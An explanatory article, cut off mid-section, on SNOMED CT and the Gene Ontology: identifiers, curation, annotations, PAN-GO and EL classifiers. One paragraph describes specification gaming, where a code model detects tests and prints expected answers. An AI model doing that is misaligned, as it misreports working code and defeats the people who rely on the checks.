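# SNOMED CT and the Gene Ontology: how far hand-written knowledge scaled, and whether agent tasks could be specified the same way

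## What SNOMED CT and the Gene Ontology contain

SNOMED CT is a formal vocabulary for health records, and the Gene Ontology (GO) is a formal vocabulary for what genes do. Both are ontologies, which in computer science are lists of the kinds of things in a field, with stated relations between them that a computer can use. Specialists wrote both largely by hand over decades. Clinicians and biologists use them every day.

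That is a little surprising, because writing knowledge into computers by hand has a poor reputation. In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers built expert systems, which reasoned from rules that specialists supplied. Getting the rules from the specialists and keeping them consistent was so slow and expensive that AI researchers called the problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

Cyc is the usual example of hand-written knowledge. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began it in Texas in 1984 to write down common sense, for example that a person can't be in two cities at once or that a dead animal stays dead. He hoped that once Cyc held enough of this, it could learn the rest by reading. Over four decades the staff wrote millions of statements in logic, and the project found some paying customers, but Cyc never began learning on its own as Lenat had planned. Large language models later picked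 up much of the same everyday knowledge from ordinary text. SNOMED CT and GO were always less ambitious. Each covers one field and mainly names and sorts the things in it. The questions are why these two lasted and whether people could specify work for AI agents (programs that use an AI model to take actions, such as running code or sending email) in the same way.

### A heart attack in SNOMED CT

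The basic unit of SNOMED CT is the concept, a single clinical meaning with a permanent number. ANS's *SNOMED CT* (2026), training slides from France's digital health agency, gives the example of concept 22298006, whose full name is "Myocardial infarction (disorder)". Its synonyms include "cardiac infarction", "heart attack" and, in French, "infarctus du myocarde". A French doctor and an English doctor can each pick the name they know, and both records will contain the same number.

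The concept also has relations to other concepts. Two are is-a relations, which state that everything of one kind is also of a broader kind. A myocardial infarction is both an ischemic heart disease and a myocardial necrosis (death of heart muscle), and a concept can have several parents like this. The other relations on the slide are attributes, which describe the condition itself. The finding site is the myocardium (the muscle of the heart), and the associated morphology (the change in the tissue) is necrosis. Relations of this kind make up a formal definition, which a program called a classifier can use to work out where a concept belongs. Concepts can still be misplaced, and Agrawal (2018) notes in *Evaluating lexical similarity and modeling discrepancies in the procedure hierarchy* that the January 2010 release did not have myocardial infarction under ischemic heart disease at all.

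Much of the practical value comes from the is-a relations. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Starter Guide* gives the example of a hospital that wants an alert for stroke patients. The hospital can write one rule about the concept "stroke" instead of listing every variety. The software will also find patients whose records contain "thrombotic stroke" or "paralytic stroke", because both concepts sit below "stroke" in the hierarchy.

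SNOMED CT includes a grammar for combining concepts, because no list could hold every combination of disease, body site and circumstance. The *Starter Guide* points out that there is no concept for intolerance to histamine. Software can build one by setting the "associated with" attribute of "intolerance to substance" to "histamine". Similarly, it can represent a father's heart attack using the concept "family history of disorder", with myocardial infarction as the disorder and the father as the relative. Rules restrict the combinations. For example, a procedure cannot have an associated morphology, because that attribute belongs only to clinical findings.

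### The nucleus in the Gene Ontology

Terms in the Gene Ontology (GO) correspond to concepts in SNOMED CT. According to GO's overview, every term has an identifier, a readable name, a written definition with references, and a place in one of three sub-ontologies, or aspects. All but the three topmost terms also have an is-a relation to another term. For example, the term "nucleus" has the identifier GO:0005634, and one of its ancestors is the broader term "organelle".

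The Gene Ontology Consortium (2025), in *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*, defines the three aspects as follows.

- Molecular function is an activity that a single gene product (usually a protein) or a complex of them performs, such as binding to DNA to switch genes on and off.
- Cellular component is the place where the gene product is active, such as the plasma membrane, or a stable complex of which it is a part.
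- Biological process is the larger program to which the activity contributes, with all the steps it takes to reach a specific biological objective. Copying DNA is one.

The Gene Ontology describes the enzyme citrate synthase with three kinds of term. The enzyme catalyses one chemical reaction (its molecular function) in the mitochondrion (a cellular component) as a step in the tricarboxylic acid cycle (a biological process), which cells use to extract energy from food.

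Information about particular genes is in the annotations, not in the terms themselves. Each annotation records that a gene product has the characteristic a GO term names, along with the evidence for it. The evidence can be an experiment on that gene product or something less direct, such as an experiment on a related gene in another species. *Changes to Gene Ontology Annotations*, a notice from the fruit fly gene database FlyBase, gives the example of the gene lmgA, which has annotations to two terms. FlyBase displays them with a relation in front, as "located_in nucleus" and "part_of anaphase-promoting complex", a protein complex that helps cells divide.

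Each annotation covers one characteristic, so it usually takes several to describe what a gene product does. Curators, the trained people who write and review entries, have also begun to link annotations into models of whole pathways, in which the activity of one gene product causes or blocks that of the next. There were 1,571 of these models in July 2025, nearly five times as many as three years earlier.

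### Where they came from

SNOMED CT is a much older project than the Gene Ontology. As Agrawal recounts, the College of American Pathologists published the Systematized Nomenclature of Pathology (SNOP) in 1965. Pathologists used it to describe a specimen by combining codes, with separate lists for the body site and the change in the tissue. The finding site and morphology of today's heart attack concept recognisably descend from those lists. The College widened SNOP to the rest of medicine as SNOMED in 1975 and revised it several times. In 2002 a version called SNOMED RT merged with Clinical Terms Version 3, from Britain's National Health Service, to form SNOMED CT.

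In 2007, nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, founded a not-for-profit body to own SNOMED CT. The body now operates as SNOMED International, and its *Members* page lists 54 members, mostly national agencies. Members pay fees based on national wealth and approve the budget and strategy.

GO began with a narrower problem. Many genes in flies, mice and yeast descend from the same ancestral genes and do similar jobs, but each species' database used different terms for those jobs, so a biologist could not search across them. The people who ran the databases agreed on one set of terms. Michael Ashburner and colleagues set out the plan in "Gene Ontology: tool for the unification of biology" (*Nature Genetics*, 2000), which Gene Ontology (2026) still cites in its data archive.

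### How large they are and who uses them

The December 2025 international edition of SNOMED CT had more than 378,000 concepts, 1.39 million names and other descriptions, and 1.33 million relationships, according to *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* (Lee, Minshall and Lau, 2026). It is still changing, and the US National Library of Medicine's download page, *SNOMED CT International Edition* (2026), lists a new release for every month of 2026 up to November.

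Health services in more than eighty countries use SNOMED CT, and some are required to. NHS Digital's *SCCI0034 SNOMED CT* (2020), a guide for the health service in England, requires it in systems that staff use at the point of care. In the United States, using it was among the conditions of a federal programme that paid for the adoption of electronic records. Clinicians record diagnoses and procedures with it, often without seeing the code numbers. Hospitals also use the coded records to trigger alerts, find patients for clinical trials and produce reports. Any one user needs only a small part of the terminology. Billing and official statistics usually use other code systems, so translation tables connect them to SNOMED CT. NLM's *SNOMED CT United States (US) Edition* (2026) links over 142,000 concepts to the diagnosis codes of the American billing system.

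GO has about a tenth as many entries as SNOMED CT. The June 2026 release had 38,263 terms, with 14,736,040 annotations for about 1.75 million gene products in 171 species, according to a notice to users, Gene Ontology's *Important* (2026). Three months earlier, Gene Ontology's *March 2026 GO Release (2026-03-25) Now Available* (2026) gave 8,883,119 annotations in 5,557 species. New research is unlikely to explain so large a change in three months. The consortium reorganised its annotation files for the June release, so the two totals most likely count different sets. The number of annotations with direct experimental support is more informative. There were 1,135,364 of those in July 2025, from more than 185,000 publications, which is roughly a tenth of either total. Most of the rest are inferences, many of them automatic.

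Biologists look up single genes in GO, but its main use is enrichment analysis. Suppose an experiment finds 200 genes unusually active in a tumour, and 1% of all human genes are annotated with "DNA repair". By chance, about two of the 200 would be DNA repair genes. If twenty are, DNA repair is probably related to how the tumour differs from healthy tissue. Software runs this comparison for thousands of terms and ranks the results by how unlikely they would be by chance. *A review on Gene Ontology evaluations* (2026) calls GO the most widely used structured vocabulary in molecular biology.

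### Names, relations, facts and tasks

People can easily mix up four different things when they reason from "experts have written down medicine" to "experts could write down what an AI agent should do".

| | In health care | In biology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vocabulary: agreed names for things | 22298006 means myocardial infarction, or heart attack | GO:0005634 means nucleus |
| Ontology: the things plus stated relations between them | A myocardial infarction is an ischemic heart disease | A nucleus is an organelle |
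| Body of asserted facts: statements about particular cases | This patient had a myocardial infarction in May | The product of lmgA is located in the nucleus |
| Task specification: what counts as doing a task correctly, precise enough to check or score | Code every diagnosis in this letter; the right answer is the set of codes on which two clinicians agreed | Predict where each of these proteins is located; the score is the share that later experiments confirm |

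SNOMED CT is a vocabulary and an ontology, and hospitals keep the facts about patients in their own records. The GO Consortium publishes both an ontology and a large body of facts. Both projects name many actions, but neither supplies task specifications. For example, SNOMED CT has a concept for laparoscopic emergency appendectomy, with attributes for the method (excision), the site (the appendix), the device (a laparoscope) and the priority (emergency). A surgeon could not operate from this description, nor could a hospital use it to judge whether the operation went well. The *Starter Guide* acknowledges this sort of limit when it says that a terminology on its own "does nothing" until someone builds it into an application.

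A knowledge base also needs a rule for interpreting missing statements. Under the open-world assumption, a missing statement is unknown, not false. If a patient's record has no entry about penicillin, the doctor should still ask about allergies. A railway timetable is read the opposite way, so if it lists no train at 3 a.m., readers can assume that none runs. GO needs the open-world reading. Its reviewed set of annotations covers 84% of human protein-coding genes, and only 47% have annotations in all three aspects, but this doesn't mean that the other 16% of genes have no function. Anyone who writes a task specification must likewise decide whether a result missing from the list of acceptable ones is wrong or just unforeseen.

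Developers often use a specification to train an AI system as well as to check its finished work. They can train a model by trial and error to increase a score, called a reward signal. For a model that writes code, the score might be the number of tests the code passes. This can lead to specification gaming, in which the model scores well on the written specification without doing what its author wanted. For example, the model might write a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers without calculating anything.

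Passing a set of tests is a narrow target. An open-ended agent task is one whose acceptable outcomes and methods nobody can list in advance. For example, a clinic manager might ask an agent to find out why patients miss their appointments and to reduce the number missed. Text reminders, evening hours or a clearer letter could all be good solutions. Cancelling unreliable patients' appointments would also reduce the number, but it would not be acceptable.

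People usually attribute the size and longevity of SNOMED CT and GO to three conditions. The first is a stable vocabulary, in which an entry keeps its meaning for years after someone has used it. The second is a lasting curation budget, since curators need salaries long after the first version is out. The third is community governance, in which the people and institutions that depend on the ontology share control over its contents.

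## The curators' view: permanent identifiers and routine editing made the vocabularies last

In 1999 it was far from obvious that a project like SNOMED CT could work. Rector (1999), in *Clinical Terminology*, pointed out that nobody had yet shown a reusable clinical terminology in widespread use, or proved that one was possible. One problem was the number of codes needed. Two kinds of burn and 200 places on the body make 400 codes, and covering depth, extent, how recent the burn is and whether it is infected raises the total to 76,800. Another problem was that medicine keeps changing, so the maintainers would have to keep revising the terminology without corrupting the records doctors had already made with it.

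SNOMED CT avoided the first problem partly through its grammar for combining concepts. The curators' less technical answer to the second is to keep each entry's meaning constant, give it a permanent number, and correct everything else about it gradually for as long as anyone uses it. In their view, hand-written knowledge scaled because writing it became routine work that many people could share and nobody had to get right the first time.

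### Fixed meanings and meaningless numbers

James Cimino's *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century* (1998) listed twelve things a medical vocabulary should have. Lee and colleagues describe the list as foundational for clinical terminologies, and *Medical Vocabularies*, a page in SNOMED International's training material for authors, covers each item in turn.

One item is that an identifier should have no meaning built into it. A decimal code that contains the hierarchy, with 1280 under 1200 and 1200 under 1000, is readable, and a search for everything that starts with 12 finds a whole category. But such a scheme has room for only ten entries at each level, an entry with two parents needs two codes, and nobody can move an entry without changing its code. In January 2010, SNOMED CT's heart attack concept was not under ischemic heart disease, and now it is.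 Its identifier, 22298006, contains no information about position, so editors could add the missing parent without changing any patient's record.

Cimino also wanted the meaning of a concept to be permanent. Editors can improve its name as long as the meaning stays the same. For example, they can rename "pacemaker" as "implantable pacemaker" when they add a separate concept for pacemakers that work through the skin. But they can't rename "non-A-non-B hepatitis" as "hepatitis C". Doctors once used the older term for viral hepatitis that was neither type A nor type B, and many, but not all, of those patients turned out to have hepatitis C. Renaming the concept would give some patients a diagnosis that no doctor ever made. The old concept has to stay, even if nobody uses it for a new patient again.

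OMIM, a catalogue of human genes and genetic disorders, keeps its identifiers but may revise what they stand for. *Disease Ontology*, a paper on describing diseases across species, gives the example of entry 168600, which changed from "Parkinson Disease" to "Parkinson Disease, Late-Onset". A database that had linked a mouse with general Parkinson's symptoms to that entry would now link it to a late-onset form that the mouse might not represent. OMIM has still been in use for decades, so fixed meanings can't be the only thing that keeps a resource in use. But they spare everyone who builds on the resource from having to check each revision for a change of meaning.

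For the same reason, SNOMED CT does not allow categories such as "pneumonia, not elsewhere classified", whose meaning depends on what else is on the list. If editors add a new kind of pneumonia, the leftover category shrinks, and last year's patient count is no longer comparable with this year's.

Finally, Cimino asked for what he called graceful evolution. Maintainers should explain what they change and why, so that users can prepare. They may add, refine and retire concepts, but they must not change a code or reuse an old one. SNOMED International can be very cautious about changes. Names in SNOMED CT used to be limited to 255 characters, which was too short for some medicinal products. The organisation consulted users, warned that a higher limit could disrupt software with the old one built in, and raised it to 4,096 in July 2026, according to its *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition*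 (2026). It lengthened no names in that release because the first longer ones, of around 330 characters, still needed investigation. It planned to publish them the following month.

Permanent identifiers are now normal elsewhere too. The World Health Organization assigns them in ICD-11, its current classification of diseases, as *Overview of ICD-11 architecture and structure* describes.

### A change request in SNOMED CT

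The December 2025 edition of SNOMED CT updated the concepts for hernia operations. According to SNOMED International, the update began with a request to review the concepts that used the words "herniorrhaphy" and "hernioplasty", two overlapping terms for repairing a hernia. SNOMED International receives thousands of requests like this each year, many through the national agencies that distribute SNOMED CT.

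SNOMED International's *End to End Work Flow* describes the form for requesting a change to a concept. On it, the requester identifies the concept, explains how people will use it, and gives evidence for the change. SNOMED International accepts only references that are open to the public, and no wikis. The requester also has to show that the content is useful internationally. A concept that only one country needs belongs in that country's own extension. The justification must be specific, and SNOMED International's *Content Request Glossary* gives "gap in terminology" as an example of one that is too vague.

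A member of the content team then takes on the request, and its status changes to "accepted", which at this stage means only that somebody will consider it. The editor checks that the proposal is understandable and useful, and that different people would apply it in the same way. SNOMED International's *Adjudication for Content Requests* also requires that it not duplicate existing content or conflict with agreements with other organisations. If the request overlaps with a larger project, SNOMED International's *SIRS to CRS Status Map* says it stays on hold until there is an editorial policy for the whole area. Possible errors get priority over other requests. When editors turn a request down, they give a reason, and the requester can appeal.

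If the request goes ahead, an author edits the concept according to the Editorial Guide, which covers names, attributes and places in the hierarchy. SNOMED International's *Content development* says that several clinician editors define and review content and settle disagreements by consensus before anything enters the terminology. They can also consult specialists. In the same December edition, a group of eye specialists agreed that "acute angle-closure glaucoma" was the wrong way to represent a sudden closure of the eye's drainage angle, which international guidelines call "acute angle closure". The editors retired the old concept and its subtypes, rather than simply renaming it, and directed users to a concept with the correct name.

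The edited content then goes through release checks. For the July 2025 edition, the editors handed their work to the release team between 5 and 10 June, according to SNOMED International's *Content Handover Meeting minutes* (2025), which left about three weeks before publication. Lee and colleagues describe more than 200 scripts that the organisation uses to test the release files automatically. These mostly check whether the files follow the rules. A script can detect an empty required field but is much less likely to detect that a correctly formatted definition is medically wrong, so a person still has to check for that.

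Much of each monthly SNOMED CT release is routine. In July 2026, editors added the British spelling "sulphate" to 429 concepts and tidied the names of more than 100 conditions caused by alcohol. They also added about 400 human chromosome bands, which they plan to use to record gene locations. The release notes link to a list of problems that the editors have agreed how to fix but haven't fixed yet.

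SNOMED International's *2023 annual report* counts 7,965 new concepts and 11,226 changes to concepts across eleven releases. The organisation completed 95% of the 4,367 requests it received, though it presumably did not grant all of those. Kaiser Permanente, an American health care company, donated 1,718 concepts that year from the vocabulary it developed for its own records.

SNOMED CT grew from 364,488 active concepts at the end of 2023 to more than 378,000 in December 2025. That is a net gain of roughly 6,800 a year after retirements, so editors must have kept adding concepts at something like the 2023 rate.

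The editors do not keep up with everything. In *Requirements for external editors of SNOMED CT International Release*, the Australian Digital Health Agency warns that SNOMED CT's size can delay both the changes users ask for and the repair of problems that editors find themselves. SNOMED International now lets outsiders with the right training and certification edit the international release directly.

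### An annotation in the Gene Ontology

GO's curators work largely from published experiments. Suppose a laboratory reports in a paper that a protein binds to methylated histones. Histones are the proteins that DNA winds around, and cells attach methyl groups and other chemical marks to them to help control which genes are active. Some years ago, a curator could have recorded the protein, the GO term "methylated histone binding", a reference to the paper and an evidence code.

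The evidence code is a short label for the kind of evidence behind an annotation. Here it would probably be IDA, "inferred from direct assay", because the experiment tested the binding itself. If the researchers had disabled the gene and observed what went wrong, the code would be IMP, "inferred from mutant phenotype". Annotations that software produces without a curator's review of each one get the code IEA, "inferred from electronic annotation", so biologists who distrust them can filter them out.

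The annotation is then published in the next release. The consortium archives its releases and asks researchers to cite the one they used, because an update can change the result of an analysis.

This annotation would have needed more work later. A protein that binds to a methylated histone might be adding marks, removing them or responding to them, and the old term did not distinguish these roles. The consortium retired that term and related ones, and added new terms for histone "writers", "erasers" and "readers". *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* reports that this change led curators to review more than 2,000 annotations by hand. A program could have deleted the old annotations quickly, but choosing the right new term required someone who understood the evidence.

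In roughly the three years to July 2025, curators drew new annotations from about 15,000 papers, and the number of annotations with direct experimental support grew by about 138,000, net of removals. But biologists have studied a few species far more than the rest, and they will never run experiments on most genes in most species.

### Family trees of genes

The consortium uses a method called PAN-GO (Phylogenetic Annotation using GO) to extend experimental results to related genes that nobody has tested. A curator examines family trees of genes from 144 organisms, from bacteria to humans, to see where the experimental results fall. If a yeast gene and a mouse gene in the same family both help to repair DNA, their common ancestor probably did too. The curator marks the function as having arisen on the branch that leads to that ancestor. All the genes descended from the ancestor inherit the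 annotation, including an untested human gene.

Genes can also lose functions. Sometimes a gene duplicates and one copy changes so much that it probably no longer does the original job. The curator can mark the loss on that copy's branch of the tree, so the genes below it do not inherit the annotation. Annotations that pass down the tree have the evidence code IBA (Inferred from Biological aspect of Ancestor).

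This raised coverage of human protein-coding genes from 68%, with experimental evidence alone, to 82% in version 1 of the human PAN-GO set. Humans have about 20,000 such genes, so the gain was nearly 3,000 genes. Version 2 raised coverage to 84%. A gene needs only one annotation to count as covered.

Coverage is also worse for organisms further from the usual laboratory animals. It averages 78% in vertebrates, 43% in plants and 35% in archaea, which are single-celled organisms that resemble bacteria. Closing these gaps would mostly require more experiments, because curators have already worked through the trees for 11,036 of the 11,952 families in which any gene has an experimental annotation.

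An inherited annotation is a guess about evolution, and some will be wrong, but the curator has recorded which branch the function arose on, so a biologist who disagrees knows what to dispute. The review also seems to help in practice. The consortium found that enrichment analysis with only the PAN-GO annotations gave far fewer results than with all human annotations, but still included the biologically relevant ones. For species outside the 144, software fits each gene into the nearest tree and copies the annotations across. These copies carry the code IEA, which distinguishes them from the reviewed set.

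### Why small statements helped

The best argument for the curators' view is that each statement is small enough to correct on its own. In the expert systems of the 1980s, the effect of one rule often depended on which other rules had already run, so a programmer who changed one had to think about the rest. A GO annotation records one claim about one gene product, with its source. A curator of fly genes in Cambridge can correct it without knowing what a curator of yeast genes in California is doing. If a new experiment contradicts the annotation, curators can remove it and leave the other million or so unchanged.

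This makes errors easier to fix and the work easy to divide. A curator can decide whether two terms for hernia repair mean the same thing without understanding all of medicine. A project can therefore add curators, or accept donations from a health care company, without first teaching everyone the whole vocabulary.

The argument works better for annotations than for the ontologies themselves. The statements in a hierarchy are also small, but an editor can't always correct them one at a time, because an is-a relation affects everything below it. If an editor puts "stroke" in the wrong place, thrombotic stroke goes there too. Retiring a few histone terms created work on 2,000 annotations. These knock-on effects are presumably why SNOMED International holds back requests that overlap with larger projects.

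### Whether this is only bookkeeping

A sceptic could accept all of this and call it good bookkeeping. Librarians also use permanent shelf marks and correct their catalogues, and nobody thinks a catalogue understands the books. The objection is partly right. Rector distinguished between what follows from a terminology and what takes medical reasoning. If a patient has diabetes, it follows from the meaning of the word that the patient has an endocrine disease. Concluding from several abnormal glucose tests that a patient has diabetes is a diagnosis, which a terminology alone can't supply.

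But in the tumour experiment from the previous section, a biologist would infer from twenty human repair genes that DNA repair was involved. Suppose one of these genes has never been tested. It is counted because an experiment showed that a related yeast gene repairs a certain kind of damage, a curator judged that the human gene inherited this function, and an is-a relation places that kind of repair under "DNA repair". If any of these were missing, the gene would not be counted.

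The first two are claims about how cells work and how genes evolved, and either could be false. If enough such claims were false, the biologist would reach the wrong conclusion about the tumour, whereas a mistake in a library catalogue only makes a book hard to find. So GO does contain knowledge, though of a simple kind, and the biologist still has to work out what the result means.

Sometimes the recorded claims conflict with an experiment in a useful way. PomBase, the fission yeast database, joined its pathway models into one large model on which researchers can overlay lists of genes. They found that some pathways seemed essential to the yeast and had only one known route through them, yet included genes the yeast could live without. There may be a second route that nobody has found, or one of the recorded statements may be wrong, and geneticists can test which explanation is right.

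## The logicians' view: formal definitions let a computer build the hierarchy

Whenever SNOMED CT's editors add a concept, they must work out which of the 378,000 others belong directly above it and which now belong below it. In *How should parthood relations be expressed in SNOMED CT?*, Baader, Schulz and colleagues call doing this by hand "hierarchy engineering" and regard it as error-prone. They would rather have editors define the new concept in logic and let a classifier find its place.

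People who credit the logic agree that permanent identifiers and careful editing matter, but they argue that nobody could keep so large a hierarchy consistent without a program to work out the consequences of each change. A small correction is only safe if the editor can see how it affects all the concepts below it, and a classifier can show that in seconds.

### A deliberately weak logic

SNOMED CT's definitions are written in a language from the EL family of description logics, which are logics for defining categories in terms of other categories. EL has named concepts, such as Disease, and roles, which are relations between two things, such as "finding site". Roles are called "attributes" in SNOMED CT. An author can combine concepts and roles in only a few ways.

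| Notation | In words | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C ⊓ D | C and D | The things that are both C and D |
| ∃r.C | has some r that is a C | The things with at least one r-relation to a C |
| C ⊑ D | every C is a D (inclusion) | The set of Cs lies inside the set of Ds |
| C ≡ D | C and D are equivalent | C ⊑ D and D ⊑ C |

Logicians call statements of inclusion or equivalence axioms. *Hierarchical Retrieval with Out-Of-Vocabulary Queries* (2025) gives an example from SNOMED CT:

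Disorder of endocrine system ≡ Disease ⊓ ∃finding site.Structure of endocrine system

Under this axiom, every endocrine disorder is a disease located somewhere in the endocrine system, and every disease located there is an endocrine disorder. The second part lets a classifier put a disease under this concept even if the author of the definition had never heard of it.

EL has no "not", "or" or "only", so an author can't define a skull fracture without brain injury, or a disease that affects only the kidneys. For years logicians built their languages around "only", because they read the links in older diagrams of knowledge that way. Reasoning in those languages turned out to be intractable once they contained definitions. By the mid-1990s most researchers had given up on finding a fast logic and were trying to make slow ones usable in practice. Baader, Brandt and Lutz recount this history in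 *Pushing the EL Envelope* (2005) and point out that SNOMED's definitions already used just "and" and "some".

They also proved that a program can classify any set of EL axioms in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. If the axioms can also use "not", or even just "or", the problem becomes ExpTime-complete, which means that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth on the worst inputs. The problem is also ExpTime-complete for a language that has just "and" and "only".

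"Or" takes a lot of computation because a program has to reason by cases. If a disease is viral or bacterial, the program has to work out what follows from each possibility, and thirty independent choices of this kind make over a billion combinations. Leaving out "or" doesn't avoid the problem if the language still has "and" and "not", since "A or B" means the same as "not (not A and not B)".

An EL classifier adds only two kinds of facts, "A is a B" and "A has some r that is a B". It never has to split the problem into cases or retract a fact. With n concepts and m roles, there can be at most n² facts of the first kind and m × n² of the second, so the process must end.

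### Deriving an is-a relation that nobody wrote

Suppose authors have written these five axioms. The third is SNOMED CT's definition of a kidney neoplasm (an abnormal growth in the kidney), as reported in *Structural Patterns under X-Rays* (López-García and Schulz, 2016). The others are simplified.

1. Neoplastic disease ⊑ Disease
2. Kidney structure ⊑ Urinary system structure
3. Neoplasm of kidney ≡ Neoplastic disease ⊓ ∃finding site.Kidney structure ⊓ ∃associated morphology.Neoplasm
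4. Kidney disease ≡ Disease ⊓ ∃finding site.Kidney structure
5. Urinary system disease ≡ Disease ⊓ ∃finding site.Urinary system structure

The classifier first breaks long definitions into short statements and gives their parts temporary names. Here it names ∃finding site.Kidney structure "Located in kidney" and ∃finding site.Urinary system structure "Located in urinary system". It then applies four completion rules until none adds anything new.

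- CR1: if A is a B, and every B is a C, then A is a C.
- CR2: if A is a B and also a C, and everything that is both is a D, then A is a D.
- CR3: if A is a B, and every B has some r that is a C, then A has some r that is a C.
- CR4: if A has some r that is a C, C is a D, and everything with some r that is a D is an E, then A is an E.

For Neoplasm of kidney, it can proceed like this.

1. By axiom 3 and CR1, it is a Neoplastic disease.
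2. By axiom 1 and CR1, it is a Disease.
3. By axiom 3 and CR3, it has a finding site that is a Kidney structure.
4. By CR4, it is Located in kidney.
5. It is now both a Disease and Located in kidney, so by axiom 4 and CR2 it is a Kidney disease.
6. By axiom 2, a Kidney structure is a Urinary system structure, so by CR4 it is Located in urinary system.
7. By axiom 5 and CR2, it is a Urinary system disease.

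The classifier derived that a kidney neoplasm is a kidney disease and a urinary system disease, though no author wrote either relation. The same rules also put Kidney disease under Urinary system disease. SNOMED CT's editors work on a "stated" version, which contains what authors wrote. Most software uses an "inferred" version, which includes the is-a relations the classifier derived.

If an author accidentally deleted the finding site from axiom 3, a neoplasm of the kidney would be defined as any neoplastic disease with a neoplasm, so the classifier would put brain tumours under it. Steps 3 to 7 would also fail, so the kidney neoplasm would no longer be classified as a kidney disease. A mistake in the anatomy could spread further. If an author listed the adrenal glands, which sit on top of the kidneys, as a kind of kidney structure, the classifier would put every adrenal disease under kidney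 disease.

The classifier would not report either mistake, because it can only detect an error that produces a contradiction, and basic EL is too weak to express one. López-García and Schulz note that SNOMED CT has no disjointness axioms, which are statements such as "nothing is both an adrenal gland and a kidney". Baader and colleagues proved that classification still takes polynomial time when disjointness is added to EL, so speed doesn't require leaving these axioms out, but somebody would have to write them.

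The editors can instead check the results. *What is the abdomen?*, a paper on SNOMED CT's anatomy, describes how they can change a body structure, run the classifier, and see whether the effects on disorders and procedures make sense. Someone would probably catch the brain tumours this way.

### How fast the classifiers are

A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow. Kazakov, Krötzsch and Simančík calculate in *The Incredible ELK* that testing every pair among 300,000 concepts, at a millisecond a pair, would take 25,000 hours, or nearly three years. The completion rules avoid this because they produce only is-a relations that hold. SNOMED CT had about 5 million of these, including indirect ones, which is less than 0.01% of the possible pairs.

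On the same four-core computer, the EL classifiers CEL and jcel each took about ten minutes to process SNOMED CT, another, Snorocket, took 25 seconds, and Kazakov and colleagues' program, ELK, took 5 seconds. Most general-purpose programs instead test whether A is a B by trying to construct an example of an A that is not a B. Baader, Lutz and Suntisrivaraporn (2007) had already found that a fairly straightforward EL program could beat highly optimised programs of this kind on large ontologies.

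In *Does SNOMED CT post-coordination scale?*, Karlsson, Nyström and Cornet later measured the gap on the July 2013 release. ELK took 3.6 seconds, and HermiT, which handles a much richer logic, took 1,900. At ELK's speed, an author can test a definition while writing it. An author who had to wait half an hour would probably save up a day's changes and then have to work out which one had caused a strange result.

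### The Gene Ontology borrows other people's hierarchies

GO uses the same kind of logic. In 2005, Baader and colleagues could describe the whole ontology as a set of EL definitions with one transitive relation (if a is part of b and b is part of c, then a is part of c). GO's fullest edition now has 121,698 relations, according to *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*, and connects GO terms to ten other ontologies on subjects such as chemicals, cell types and anatomy.

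These connections save GO's editors from maintaining their own classification of chemicals. For example, they can define glucose biosynthesis as a biosynthetic process whose output is glucose. The chemical ontology ChEBI classes glucose as a hexose, a sugar with six carbon atoms, so a classifier can place glucose biosynthesis under hexose biosynthesis. If chemists correct a molecule's classification in ChEBI, the next run of the classifier can move the biological processes that make it or break it down, though errors in ChEBI can spread to GO in the same way.

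Most biologists never see this logic. Two simpler editions of GO leave out the links to other ontologies, and the simplest has just five types of relation. Someone running an enrichment analysis benefits from the logic only because it helped GO's editors put terms in the right places in the hierarchy.

### Many concepts have no full definition

A classifier can use only the definitions it is given. SNOMED CT distinguishes fully defined concepts (which it calls "sufficiently defined") from primitive ones. A fully defined concept has an equivalence axiom, so anything that meets its conditions belongs under it. A primitive concept has only an inclusion axiom, which gives conditions that every instance must meet but that aren't enough to qualify something as an instance.

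A concept goes under a primitive concept only if an author puts it there, directly or by way of something already below it. *User-Directed Coordination in SNOMED CT*, by Cornet, Nyström and Karlsson, gives an example from the July 2012 release. One name for the concept "clinically significant macular edema", a swelling in the retina, was "clinically significant diabetic macular edema", but the concept was not under "diabetic macular edema". Even if authors had added the missing link to diabetes, the classifier would not have moved it there, because "diabetic macular edema" was primitive.

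Only a minority of SNOMED CT's concepts had full definitions, which is surprising for a terminology famous for its logic. *Enriching a primary health care version of ICD-10 using SNOMED CT mapping*, a Swedish study from around 2010, reported full definitions for 13% of all concepts and 63% of those it used for primary care, so the editors had evidently put more work into common conditions. In the July 2013 release, Karlsson and colleagues counted 68,068 equivalence axioms among 297,315, or 23%.

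Today's share is probably higher, because the editors are still converting concepts. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT February 2026 International Edition* (2026) describes revising middle ear inflammation and all the concepts under it, with full definitions where possible. *SNOMED CT May 2026 International Edition* (2026) reports the same kind of work on osteoarthritis. *SNOMED CT June 2026 International Edition* (2026) records a review of surgical openings such as colostomies, in which the editors removed hand-stated parents that had full definitions of their own. They stated only the nearest primitive parent and left the classifier to derive the others.

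The share is unlikely to approach 100%, because attributes such as finding site and morphology probably can't define a concept like horse. López-García and Schulz found that eleven of the eighteen hierarchies they examined, including organisms, substances and body structures, contained no stated relations other than is-a. Those eleven held about 37% of all concepts in January 2015. The classifier takes these hierarchies as given, including the anatomy it uses to sort diseases.

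*Investigating subsumption in SNOMED CT* (Bodenreider, Smith and colleagues, 2007) compared the attributes of each concept in the January 2004 release with those of its parents. In 51% of cases the attributes were the same, so the formal description did not distinguish the child from its parent.

The 51% is a share of parent–child relations (193,957 of 377,681), so a concept with three parents counts three times, though later authors often report it as a share of concepts. The percentage also varies widely between subjects.

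| Kind of concept | Parent–child relations with no difference in attributes |
| --- | --- |
| Specimen | 14% |
| Procedure | 23% |
| Disorder | 24% |
| Body structure | 46% |
| Clinical finding other than a disorder | 68% |
| Organism | 100% |
| Substance | 100% |

The 100% for organisms and substances just means that these hierarchies had no attributes to compare. The 24% for disorders is more worrying, because disorders are where the logic should work best. Bodenreider and colleagues looked at a small number of these and found that most of the descriptions were incomplete. For example, bullous lichen planus is an itchy skin disease with blisters, but its description didn't include the blisters, so a classifier could not have inferred from it that this was a blistering disease.

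The logicians' claim is therefore strongest for procedures, specimens and disorders, where a concept often combines a place in the body with a change or action. A classifier can save authors a great deal of work in these areas. In most other parts of SNOMED CT, people built the hierarchy by hand.

### Letting users combine concepts

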